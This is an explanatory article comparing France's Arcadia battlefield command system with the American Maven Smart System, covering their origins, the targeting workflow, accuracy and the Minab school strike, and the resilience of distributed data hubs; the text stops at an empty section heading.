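# Arcadia: France's sovereign AI combat data system and its American model, Maven

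## What the French general announced

Arcadia is a command system that the French armed forces are developing with French companies. It collects battlefield data, shares it among command posts and uses artificial intelligence (AI) to help officers work through it. France offers it as an alternative to the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which NATO bought in 2025. The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone and surveillance data. The French Army presented Arcadia under that name in June 2026. According to Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*, it will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest.

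Two months before the June presentation, a French general described a very similar system. General Benoît Desmeulles commands the French 1st Army Corps, which would lead France's land forces and those of several allies in a major war. On 11 April 2026, he briefed three reporters at Montmorillon, a military camp in western France. He was there for Orion 26, an exercise in which a hostile country invades a NATO member and the alliance fights back. Ruitenberg of the trade outlet Defense News reported on 16 April that, according to Desmeulles, the armed forces and their partners were working on "a sovereign system that will essentially be the equivalent of Maven."

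### The parts of the claim

Desmeulles packed several claims into a few sentences, and they can turn out true or false separately.

The general began with data, which he called the ammunition of the command post. He said his corps was already getting "very, very good" results from putting data at the centre of its work, though it still had a little way to go. He then described a future system that would be distributed, so that people in different places could work on the same data, and would use "highly advanced" AI, of a kind he did not specify. It would also be sovereign, which he presented as both a principle to hold to and a French strength. He called it "essentially" the equivalent of Maven, which allows for some differences between the two.

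Ruitenberg reported that the system might be ready a few months after the briefing and that troops could train with it in September 2027, seventeen months after the briefing. Both dates could be right if an early version was due in 2026 and a version fit for a large exercise a year later, but Desmeulles declined to give specifics. A second article from the same briefing, Defense News' *France puts mobile corps command to the test in major war scenario* (2026), includes only the earlier date, reporting that France would add the capability "in coming months". Neither article gives the dates as direct quotations. Ruitenberg wrote both, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

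The reports do not give the system's name or price, or list its partners. Ruitenberg mentions Mistral AI, Comand AI, ChapsVision and Safran's AI business as background on the French industry, but the general did not say that any of them was building the system.

### An army corps and its command posts

The role of a corps helps explain why its commander would care so much about data. General Pierre Schill, the French Army's chief of staff, described the army's large formations to a parliamentary committee two days before the Montmorillon briefing, in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 51* (2026). Brigades make up divisions, and divisions make up a corps. Each level is responsible for a certain depth of ground, which for a division is roughly the hundred kilometres in front of it. The French Army has two divisions and one corps. According to Schill, the corps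 is distinguished less by its size than by its ability to combine as many military functions as possible, including long-range artillery, helicopters, air defence, electronic warfare and supply.

In this phase of Orion 26, Desmeulles commanded a corps of some 120,000 troops, almost none of whom were present. Each of its five divisions consisted only of its headquarters, which were French, Polish, British, Italian and Spanish. Software from the French firm Masa Group simulated the fighting, so the corps practised little besides command.

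Command and control (C2) is the process, people and equipment through which a commander plans, orders and follows an operation. Reports come in to the command post, where the staff works out what they mean. The commander decides, orders go out, and new reports show what has changed, which starts the cycle again. Schill told the deputies that the point was to decide faster than the enemy.

Until recently a corps command post was a big, fixed affair. Desmeulles remembered the NATO headquarters in Afghanistan as a city in itself, which nobody imagined moving. The war in Ukraine has made such places dangerous, since distance from the front no longer protects them, and the French have split theirs into three:

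- The forward post, CP1, works from six armoured vehicles some 80 to 100 kilometres from the fighting. It has about 50 people where there used to be 500.
- The second post, farther back, handles logistics and support from the host country.
- The third stays in the citadel of Lille, in northern France, with about 90% of the staff and the main data infrastructure.

The headquarters has been in Lille since 2005, according to the Armée de Terre's leaflet *Corps de réaction rapide*, which dates from when the formation was still called Rapid Reaction Corps-France. The formation took its present name in January 2026.

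This split is what "distributed" means in practice. A commander under camouflage netting near Poitiers depends on analysts in Lille, and a mixture of satellite, radio and mobile networks has to carry the data between them. Desmeulles said that none of it made sense unless it was connected. But connection also makes a post easier to find. On the Thursday of the exercise, three lieutenants playing the enemy found the forward post fairly easily by tracking its electronic emissions and then sending up a small drone to look. On the Saturday, a decoy post with fake emissions cost them time. A system that ties command posts together therefore has to work over links that an enemy can detect, jam or destroy.

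### Too much to read

Armies have always gathered more information than they could use, but the gap has widened. According to TNW's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*, satellites, radars, drones, electronic sensors and individual soldiers now all feed the same picture. Together they produce far more information than any commander can read. The French Army magazine *Combats futurs* (2024) describes a battlefield that grows more "transparent" as the means of capturing information multiply. Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026) puts the volume in future wars at millions of data items a minute.

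If just one million items a minute reached a headquarters of 500 people, each person would have to take in about 33 every second. At the new forward post, with 50 people, each would have to take in more than 300. Nobody can read that fast, so software has to do the first sorting, and its designers influence what the general sees.

"AI" covers at least two different kinds of tool. Project Maven began with models that learn from images to pick out objects, such as a vehicle under trees in drone footage. The other kind is the large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and draft documents. French officials already use LLMs. Since late 2024 the armed forces ministry has run a platform named GenIAI on its secure internal network for translation, summaries and administrative work. It has more than 100,000 users, according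 to RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). The French Army also has its own language model for staff officers, Berthier. Desmeulles did not say which kind of AI he had in mind, though a system comparable to Maven would probably need both.

### How sure is the link to Arcadia?

Desmeulles did not name a system. The case that he meant Arcadia rests on a briefing on 4 June, in which General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, told journalists that Arcadia "is our response to Maven". Ruitenberg (2026) also reported this briefing in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*, but did not say that the two generals meant the same system.

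Their descriptions still match closely. Both men compared the French system to Maven. Desmeulles wanted it distributed, and Justel called Arcadia "highly decentralized", with servers in the field instead of a distant central cloud. Desmeulles wanted France to remain sovereign, and Justel said that NATO's use of Maven raised issues of digital sovereignty. The builders were described in April as the armed forces and unnamed partners, and in June as the army, the general staff and the ministry's digital body, together with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus.

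Orion 26 is better evidence than any shared wording that the two statements refer to the same system. Justel said that the army had already tested Arcadia in the exercise, and Desmeulles was taking part in it when he spoke. Ebbutt's *French Army tests new C2 approach during Exercise ‘Orion 26’* reports that new command-and-control technology for the 1st Corps and the 1st Division was central to the exercise's land component. Desmeulles, the corps commander, was therefore probably referring to Arcadia when he spoke of a French answer to Maven.

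Desmeulles described a capability that France was going to add, while Justel described one that it had already tried out, although a prototype in trials would fit both descriptions. Arcadia is a "data-management system" in Ruitenberg's April report and a battlefield command system in the June one. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, also classes it under command and control. The difference may be one of emphasis, since a command system of this sort largely manages data, but much of the April language would also fit a better database.

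France also has other projects in the same field. When Schill told parliament on 9 April where more money was going, he named Artemis IA, the ministry's programme for processing very large amounts of defence data. Desmeulles may have been referring partly to Artemis IA, but that would not change much, because Justel said that Arcadia builds on Artemis. *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, an article in the newsletter thewaldbrief, says that in 2025 the French military dropped a joint data-analysis project, SIA C2, and bought the Danish software SitaWare instead. SitaWare is a poor candidate because Danish software would be strange proof of French sovereignty.

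Desmeulles was very probably talking about Arcadia, or about the effort that the army soon presented under that name. However, he did not name the system, and the dates he gave were his own expectation. Nothing shows that they were an official delivery schedule for Arcadia.

### Who does what in Paris

Four French bodies recur in the story of the project.

- **The general staff** (*état-major des armées*) works under the chief of the defence staff and directs the operations of the army, navy and air force together; Justel's army staff is a separate body that prepares the land forces.
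- **The DGA** (*Direction générale de l'armement*) is the procurement agency, whose mission, in the words of the Ministère des Armées' *DP Eurosatory 2024* (2024), includes equipping the forces "de façon souveraine", in a sovereign way.
- **AMIAD**, the ministry's agency for defence AI, dates from 1 May 2024 and has the task of getting AI into use across the ministry faster and on a larger scale.
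- **The CND** (*Commissariat au numérique de défense*) is responsible for the ministry's digital systems, and is the "Defense Digital Commission" that Justel listed among those working on an alternative to Maven.

No single body holds all the money and authority. The head of the DGA and the chief of the defence staff jointly run the budget line for the forces' equipment, as the chairman of the parliamentary defence committee noted in Theatrum Belli's *Audition d’Emmanuel Chiva, délégué général de l’armement* (2025). Desmeulles is a keen customer who heads none of the four bodies, so he is a good source on what a corps needs from such a system but a weaker one on when it will arrive.

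### What the claim leaves open

Justel added that Arcadia would follow NATO's standards for connecting national systems and be open to any manufacturer, and that its language model would leave decisions to commanders. The April reports do not include these three points.

- Which Maven is the yardstick, the Pentagon programme or the Palantir software, and how much of it must a French system match to count as an equivalent?
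- What does it take, in servers, networks and software, to put data at the centre of a command post and keep the work going when a link fails?
- How much of Arcadia can France run, inspect and repair without another country's consent?
- Can it exchange data with allies who have already chosen Maven?
- Can a new supplier really plug in, and who pays for the system?
- Where does the software's advice end and the officer's decision begin?
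- What has worked in trials so far, and when will a corps be able to take the system to war?

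## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

"Maven" can mean Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017; the Maven Smart System (MSS), which grew out of it; or MSS NATO, the alliance's version. The Smart System displays the image-recognition software's findings on a map alongside other data, and helps a staff take a target from first sighting to strike.

When Desmeulles promised an equivalent of Maven, Ruitenberg explained the name to readers as the programme for drone and surveillance data. The general was probably thinking of the Maven Smart System, because he wanted people in different places to work on the same data, which image recognition alone does not let them do. Justel's comment in June supports this reading. Rommen reported in *NATO drills* that Justel asked whether "we should adopt Maven blindly", and he was referring to the Maven that NATO uses. The French system therefore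 has to be judged against the Smart System, of which image recognition is only a part.

### From drone footage to a command system

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed around the clock, and there were too few analysts to watch all the footage. Satellites made the problem worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Both examples come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

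Bob Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up a team to apply AI to the problem. SDQuebec's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) dates his memo to 26 April 2017. The memo gave the project its official name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

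The Smart System came later and began in a corps headquarters, the same level of command as Desmeulles's. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* dates its start to late 2020, when the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps held the first of its Scarlet Dragon exercises. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes 90-day cycles in which developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and developers revised it in response to their complaints. At least 21 companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought them in and dropped them as the need changed. Cukor said that AI can't be bought the way ammunition is.

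In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for MSS worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the system would serve thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For the 2027 budget year alone it has requested $2.3 billion, though that sum also covers the Joint Fires Network, a second battle-management platform.

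The number of users has grown even faster than the contract. MSS reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Palantir claims that the user base doubles every six months. Growth fits that rate almost exactly up to January and looks a little slower since then. On 1 October the Marine Corps extended licences to authorised staff at every level. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that MSS had by then replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

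On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make MSS a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Harper wrote about the deadline a week before it fell. A month later Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, described further expansion but did not say that the change of status was complete.

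Vincent also quotes a Marine Corps message that calls MSS government-owned and contractor-operated. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if MSS became the single platform for American command and control, the choice "would lock them in for a decade". French officials worry about depending on Palantir, a foreign company, but the US government also depends on it to some extent.

NATO bought its version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months, one of the fastest in NATO's history, according to the French defence site Opexnews. Accounts differ on whether MSS NATO can do everything the American version does. Individual allies are also buying from Palantir. In December, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* that Poland, which supplied one of the divisional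 headquarters under Desmeulles in Orion 26, had given the company a $300 million contract covering every branch of its forces.

### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose an enemy parks a truck-mounted missile launcher beside a farm. The Pentagon's public demonstrations and Probasco's account of the exercises show roughly what would happen next in MSS.

1. Data comes in. A drone films the farm, a satellite passes overhead and a listening station picks up a radio nearby. Many of these sensors use their own data formats, so the software first has to make their output fit together. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 separate sources into its copy of MSS in 2024.
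2. A computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, goes through the video. It picks out the launcher, labels it and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen.
3. The detection appears on a map. The user can compare it there with radar and radio reports from the same spot, and can see friendly forces and civilian populations in the area.
4. An analyst checks the label. If it looks right, a few clicks turn the yellow box into an entry in the targeting queue.
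5. The software suggests aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher and ranks them, using the time to strike, the distance and the fuel each would need. An officer chooses one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. After the strike, the sensors look again. Analysts judge the damage and store their assessment in the same system.

Military staffs did all of this long before MSS, but more slowly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the process used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Most of the time saved therefore comes from connecting the steps, and an army with excellent image recognition could still miss out on it.

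Language models are a newer part of MSS. An officer can ask a question in plain words and get an answer drawn from reports and documents, or ask for courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. A model can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Palantir supplies these functions through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and the underlying model has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic.

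In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that fitting other models into classified systems took a lot of work. France could have the same problem if Arcadia relied on a single company for its language model, even a French one.

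Accounts of MSS also differ somewhat on what kind of system it is. The former defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop distinguished between a platform that shows the situation and shares intelligence, and one that a staff uses to command. With the first, the staff draws up targets and hands them over for people to review, while with the second it runs the targeting itself from the platform. The official treated the second as a possible future, but in the demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user can already order a strike from the same screen, so MSS has moved at least part of the way towards being a command platform.

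### How well it works

According to Probasco, MSS let about 20 people in XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed soldiers, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

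A hundredfold saving would matter greatly to a French corps with so few people left in its forward command post. But Probasco set out to explain how the Army built the software, and left aside the details of its use. Most of her evidence came from people who had built or used the system, and the comparison is between exercises with practice targets and a real war. Her study is good evidence that MSS saves a lot of labour, but much weaker evidence for the exact ratio.

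Army leaders wanted to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one. For a team of 20, that is 50 decisions an hour each, or 72 seconds per decision. An officer can confirm a clear image in that time, but checking whether a building's use has changed since the last report could take far longer.

Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Software with that error rate can show analysts where to look first, but it should not make the final judgment. Soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps noticed the weather problem and worked with the developers to reduce it.

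These results are out of date because computer vision has improved since 2024, and CSIS reports that by all accounts MSS now performs far better than it did then. But the conditions that caused trouble remain. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting still catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A French corps fighting in Europe would also have to find hidden enemy forces through cloud and tree cover.

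Newer figures come mostly from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of MSS. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Stanley later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced computer-vision models for Maven, said language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision.

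All of these numbers measure output and none measures errors, so a system that quickly found the wrong targets would score just as well. The first-day figure also partly reflects earlier work, since the United States had been compiling lists of fixed targets in the region for decades. A staff that had to find moving launchers on the first day of a war in Europe would not have that advantage.

Pentagon officials name other limits. Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data centre. Stanley said the military was very good at tactical uses but not at linking supply and procurement data for a war lasting months. That gap would affect Desmeulles's second command post, which handles logistics. The Pentagon also wants MSS at the core of a larger plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and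 commanders, but Congress's auditors found in April 2025 that it still had no framework to guide that plan.

### The strikes on Iran

The use of MSS in Iran is well documented. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The role of MSS in the war's worst known mistake is much less clear.

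On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Less than two weeks later, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". Early reports gave at least 175 dead, but in late November *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children.

Former officials and others familiar with the campaign attributed the school strike to human error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), although many people had immediately blamed AI. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for years. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources listed the school, but the analysts either missed this or never entered it in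 the database. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas people had chosen this fixed target in advance.

The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note saying the site was a school, and describes flaws in the targeting databases. O'Connor also mentions reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These accounts can all be true. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a system like MSS will show a barracks on the map, and every later step can work as designed while relying on that error. The public evidence points to bad data as the main cause, but it does not show whether the software recommended the target or made anyone less likely to question it.

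Critics worry mainly about speed. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the system's output, and that a design flaw can do outsized damage when software handles so much of the process. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

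Minab does not fit that argument neatly. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally recheck fixed targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so nobody had to approve the school in 86 seconds. The number of targets may still have mattered, because the same reviewers had a very long list to check.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, instead emphasizes false assumptions that nobody challenges, which in his experience often lead to civilian deaths. He says AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same mistakes faster. He wants armies to check results afterwards and to ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, which armies rarely request. France is still deciding what Arcadia should contain, so it could ask for such features from the start.

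American forces made deadly mistakes before they had these tools. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) cites two strikes that preceded the one on the school in Minab, Iran. A 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians. The government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Accountability was weak after those strikes and has been slow after Minab. In July lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released them.

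Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, defended the tools in March, saying they help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. He also insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news. That addresses the fear that a machine fires by itself, but not the complaint about what the humans knew when they approved the strike.

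The Pentagon and its supplier, Palantir, have said less about MSS itself. In early April Palantir told DefenseScoop that it was proud to support the American military and referred questions about Maven to the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials declined to comment, citing operational security. The former defence official quoted in that article thought this was a mistake. The official said that AI was not running the war, but that people could easily believe it was after watching the Pentagon's own demonstration video.

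The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures since the strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. This could help, since an automatic comparison with a public map, which some targeting experts have proposed, might well have flagged the school. But the same officers would then rely on software both to speed up strikes and to catch errors.

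In Iran, MSS let the Americans make decisions at the speed General Schill wants for French commanders. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in late November. Feldstein thinks American leaders confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. No command system, including a French equivalent of MSS, can determine for leaders whether strikes are bringing victory closer.

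### What an equivalent would have to do

A French system could have a very different design from MSS and still count as its equivalent if it did the same work. On the American record, that means five functions:

- Data fusion: taking in many kinds of sensor data and reports, including from sources that its designers did not plan for, and showing them on one shared map.
- Detection: finding and labelling objects in video and satellite images, with a known error rate in bad weather and against camouflage.
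- Targeting workflow: carrying a target from detection through human review, choice of weapon and approval to the assessment of damage, all in one system.
- Planning aid: helping a staff to question its own data in plain language and to draft and compare courses of action.
- Use at scale: serving many headquarters at once, on classified networks, through weeks of real fighting. France needs far fewer accounts than the Pentagon's 100,000, but its corps would depend on them just as much.

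## How Arcadia stores, shares and processes battlefield data

Each of those five functions needs data that a staff can still reach while moving and under attack. General Justel's main technical argument for Arcadia is that servers in the field meet this need better than the distant central cloud that he says Maven depends on.

### What "centred on data" means

Each military program traditionally had its own database. Artillery officers used one program and logistics officers another, and anyone who needed information from both had to copy it across by hand, as American analysts did before MSS. In a data-centred headquarters, reports go into a common store, and every program with permission can read from it.

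One measurement can then serve several people. Cols Bleus (2025), the French Navy's magazine, gives the example of a technical measurement from a piece of equipment. A mechanic can use it to predict a breakdown, a cyber specialist may find the first sign of an attack in it, and an operations officer can combine it with other reports to understand the situation. The cyber specialist and the operations officer can't use the measurement if it is stored in a maintenance database that only mechanics can open.

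The hard part is agreeing on what the data describes. Suppose one report mentions "the bridge by the mill", a second gives coordinates and a third is an aerial photograph. Software has to determine that all three show the same bridge and which is the newest. Data specialists call the agreed list of things, properties and relations an ontology. Hubert Legrand, a retired general who now handles government relations for a division of Thales, writes in Theatrum Belli's *Le combat en réseau data-centré* that the army needs experts in this field and is culturally somewhat behind.

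The French armed forces' ambition to master data predates Arcadia. In July 2022, their joint centre for concepts and doctrine (CICDE) wrote in *Commandement et contrôle interarmées en environnement multimilieux-multichamps* that, by the 2030s, the ability to make better decisions than an enemy would depend on "mastering data". The paper was exploratory and had no programme attached.

"Distributed" is more ambiguous. It can describe the people, such as a staff working from three command posts, or the data, when several servers hold it instead of one. Those servers may not each have a full copy, and Justel's argument depends heavily on whether they do.

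### The parts that France has described

Most of what is known about the hardware comes from Justel's briefing of 4 June. *Francia pondrá a prueba su propio sistema de mando*, a page from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, reprints Ruitenberg's article on the briefing. Justel said Arcadia would connect all command posts to servers in the field through a mesh network. The army already has a network of these servers, called data hubs, and is acquiring more. Justel did not give their number or capacity.

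A data hub stores data and shares it locally, so a staff does not need a link to France for every question. Cols Bleus lists storage, processing capacity and connectivity as the tools forces need at the tactical level, and a hub plausibly combines the three. In Legrand's scheme, hubs connect the command systems to those of specialised branches such as intelligence. He thinks the division should run the digital side of the battle, while the corps would probably manage the data for the whole network, which would give Desmeulles's headquarters a lot of new work.

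In a mesh network, each node connects to several others. If three command posts are linked by radio and each link works 70% of the time, two posts that can use only their direct link can communicate 70% of the time. If they can also send traffic through the third post, they can communicate about 85% of the time, because they lose contact only when the direct link and the detour are both down.

The type of link is less certain. General Schill told deputies in April that the revised military budget law would pay for more satellite access, new Contact radios and a mix of networks inside command posts, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, du général d’armée Pierre Schill* (2026). Legrand wants to use everything from short-wave radio to 5G and satellites, partly so that military signals blend in with civilian ones. Neither man tied these links to Arcadia by name,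 though a mesh between moving command posts would need similar ones.

Arcadia's data processing comes at least partly from Artemis.IA, which C4ISRNet's *France approves final phase of Artemis big-data processing platform* traces back to 2017. In June 2022 the DGA placed the first order for an operational version with Athea, a joint venture of Thales and Atos. DGA's *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022) describes a modular platform for analysing data of every kind and finding connections in it. Military intelligence would get it first, from 2023. The DGA also planned versions for cyber security, maintenance, soldiers' health and maritime surveillance, and a development kit that would let companies and universities add their own applications.

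A command system could reuse much of this, especially the software that imports many formats and links reports about the same object. But Justel said only that Arcadia builds on Artemis, so which components it inherits and how well they suit a command system can only be inferred. The first users were intelligence staff, and software that suits them may not work well in an armoured vehicle.

Berthier, the army's language model, is named after Napoleon's chief of staff, who turned the emperor's intentions into written orders. Justel listed three uses for it: synthesising information, retrieving operational data and helping to draft proposed courses of action. A language model learns from text before anyone deploys it, so it cannot contain this morning's enemy positions. Ordinary software usually handles retrieval by searching a data store for relevant reports and passing them to the model with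 the officer's question. Berthier very likely works this way. If so, its answers can be no more current or complete than the data in the hub.

Justel did not describe a function for recognizing objects in images, the task Project Maven started with. The French system probably has one, because Safran.AI, one of the companies working on Arcadia, makes software that finds objects in satellite pictures.

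### The layers

Arcadia has several layers, and Thales plans to bid on all of them, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). Each layer is a group of components that does one job for the components above it, and a buyer can in principle order each layer from a different firm. Thales built its contender in five months.

A Thales white paper offers a good idea of what such layers might be. Besson, Chenebeau and colleagues, in *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle*, set out the company's general design for a command system with AI. From the bottom up, it looks roughly like this:

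- Computers, anywhere from a data centre to the onboard machine of a vehicle, with an operating system and a program that spreads the work among them and keeps it going when one fails.
- Storage, security and access control, which determine who may read which item.
- Services for data and AI, which import reports, record where each item came from, and retrain and test the models.
- The functions that officers see, such as the map, the planning tools and assistants that answer questions in plain language.

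Any system that does Arcadia's job needs all four, so the French layers may be similar. But this is a reconstruction from one bidder's sales literature, and France may have divided the layers differently.

### An illustration: planning a river crossing

The following example is invented. It assumes Arcadia works as Justel describes and borrows several processing steps from Besson and colleagues, who were not writing about Arcadia.

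A corps has to get a division across a river. Its staff works from a forward post, a logistics post and a headquarters in Lille, each with its own data hub.

1. Reports come in overnight. Drones film the far bank, engineers send measurements of the current and the banks, and the logistics post records three convoys on the road, each with one floating bridge. Every report goes to the nearest hub, which copies it to the other two whenever a link is available.
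2. Image-recognition software marks twelve tanks on the far bank. A second program groups them into three platoons and keeps estimating where they are after the drones lose sight of them. A third estimates what the enemy is likely to do. An officer notices that two of the marks are the same tank, filmed twice, and merges them.
3. Mapping software colours the ground by how easily each kind of unit can cross it. Two sites remain. The northern one is narrow but open to enemy fire. The southern one has woods down to the water, which hide the infantry, but the division would need all three bridges there.
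4. A staff officer asks Berthier to summarise the engineers' reports and to find out how many bridges are on their way. The answer is three. Berthier then drafts two courses of action, one for each site. The staff corrects them, and the commander chooses the south.
5. At 4.20 a.m. one of the convoys breaks down, and the logistics post enters this in its hub. At 4.25 a missile destroys the post. The hub had last managed to copy its data to the others at 4.10.

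The corps still has its map, its data on the enemy platoons and the plan. It would have lost them all if the system had kept everything at the logistics post. But the plan needs three bridges and only two are coming. The only server that recorded the breakdown no longer exists, so someone will have to telephone the convoys.

### Are several hubs safer than one cloud?

Justel argues for decentralisation because it preserves "the autonomy of what remains" after "destruction or loss of connection". Decentralisation works much better against loss of connection than against destruction.

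The first risk is that an attack destroys the data. Suppose that k hubs each hold a full copy, and that each hub survives an attack with probability p, independently of the others. Each copy is lost with probability 1 − p, so all k are lost with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With three hubs and p = 0.6, the chance of losing every copy is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the data survives with probability 0.936. These values are illustrative, since France has published no estimate of how long a hub would last in a war.

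The higher survival probability in the formula comes from copying the data, not just distributing it. If each of the three hubs held a different third of the data, with no copies, the complete set would survive only if all three hubs did. The probability of that is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, compared with 0.6 for a single hub. Justel said that the French design "distributes the data", which could mean full copies at each hub, a different part at each hub or, more probably, something in between.

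A cloud would not necessarily do worse. A data centre a thousand kilometres from the front might well have a 0.95 chance of surviving, which is higher than the chance that at least one of three hubs survives if each has a 0.6 chance. Large cloud operators also keep copies at several sites. If missiles were the only danger, an army could reasonably choose the cloud.

If a staff keeps all its data in a distant cloud, the data is safe, but the staff cannot reach it once the enemy jams the link. With a hub in the next vehicle, the staff can keep working with everything that arrived before the jamming. Defence24's *France tests missiles and AI* (2026) makes this case from the war in Ukraine, where links have proved fragile. The ministère des Armées (2025) also says that relying on connectivity and networks makes a command vulnerable. It recommends dispersing the command's functions and preparing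 a degraded mode, a way to carry on with less. Justel is right on this point, at least about any system that keeps no data at the command post.

The calculation also assumed that the hubs fail independently, but in a war they often would not. A powerful jammer blocks many links in the same area at once. Hubs of the same type probably run the same software, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. A faulty update would also affect all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event like these disables every hub, on top of each hub's separate risk of failure.

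| Hubs with a full copy | Chance that a usable copy survives, independent failures only | The same, with a 10% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | 84% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 89.99% |

With three hubs, the shared failure more than doubles the risk of losing everything, from 6.4% to 15.8%. Buying more hubs helps little, because the risk can never fall below 10%. The army would gain more by running different software on some of the hubs or installing updates on a few at a time, although both make the network harder to maintain.

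Copying data between hubs has risks too. Legrand points out that an enemy can deceive AI with false data, and a mesh would spread a false report to every hub. Hubs also have to transmit to copy data, and electronic emissions gave away the forward post in Orion 26.

### How centralised is Maven?

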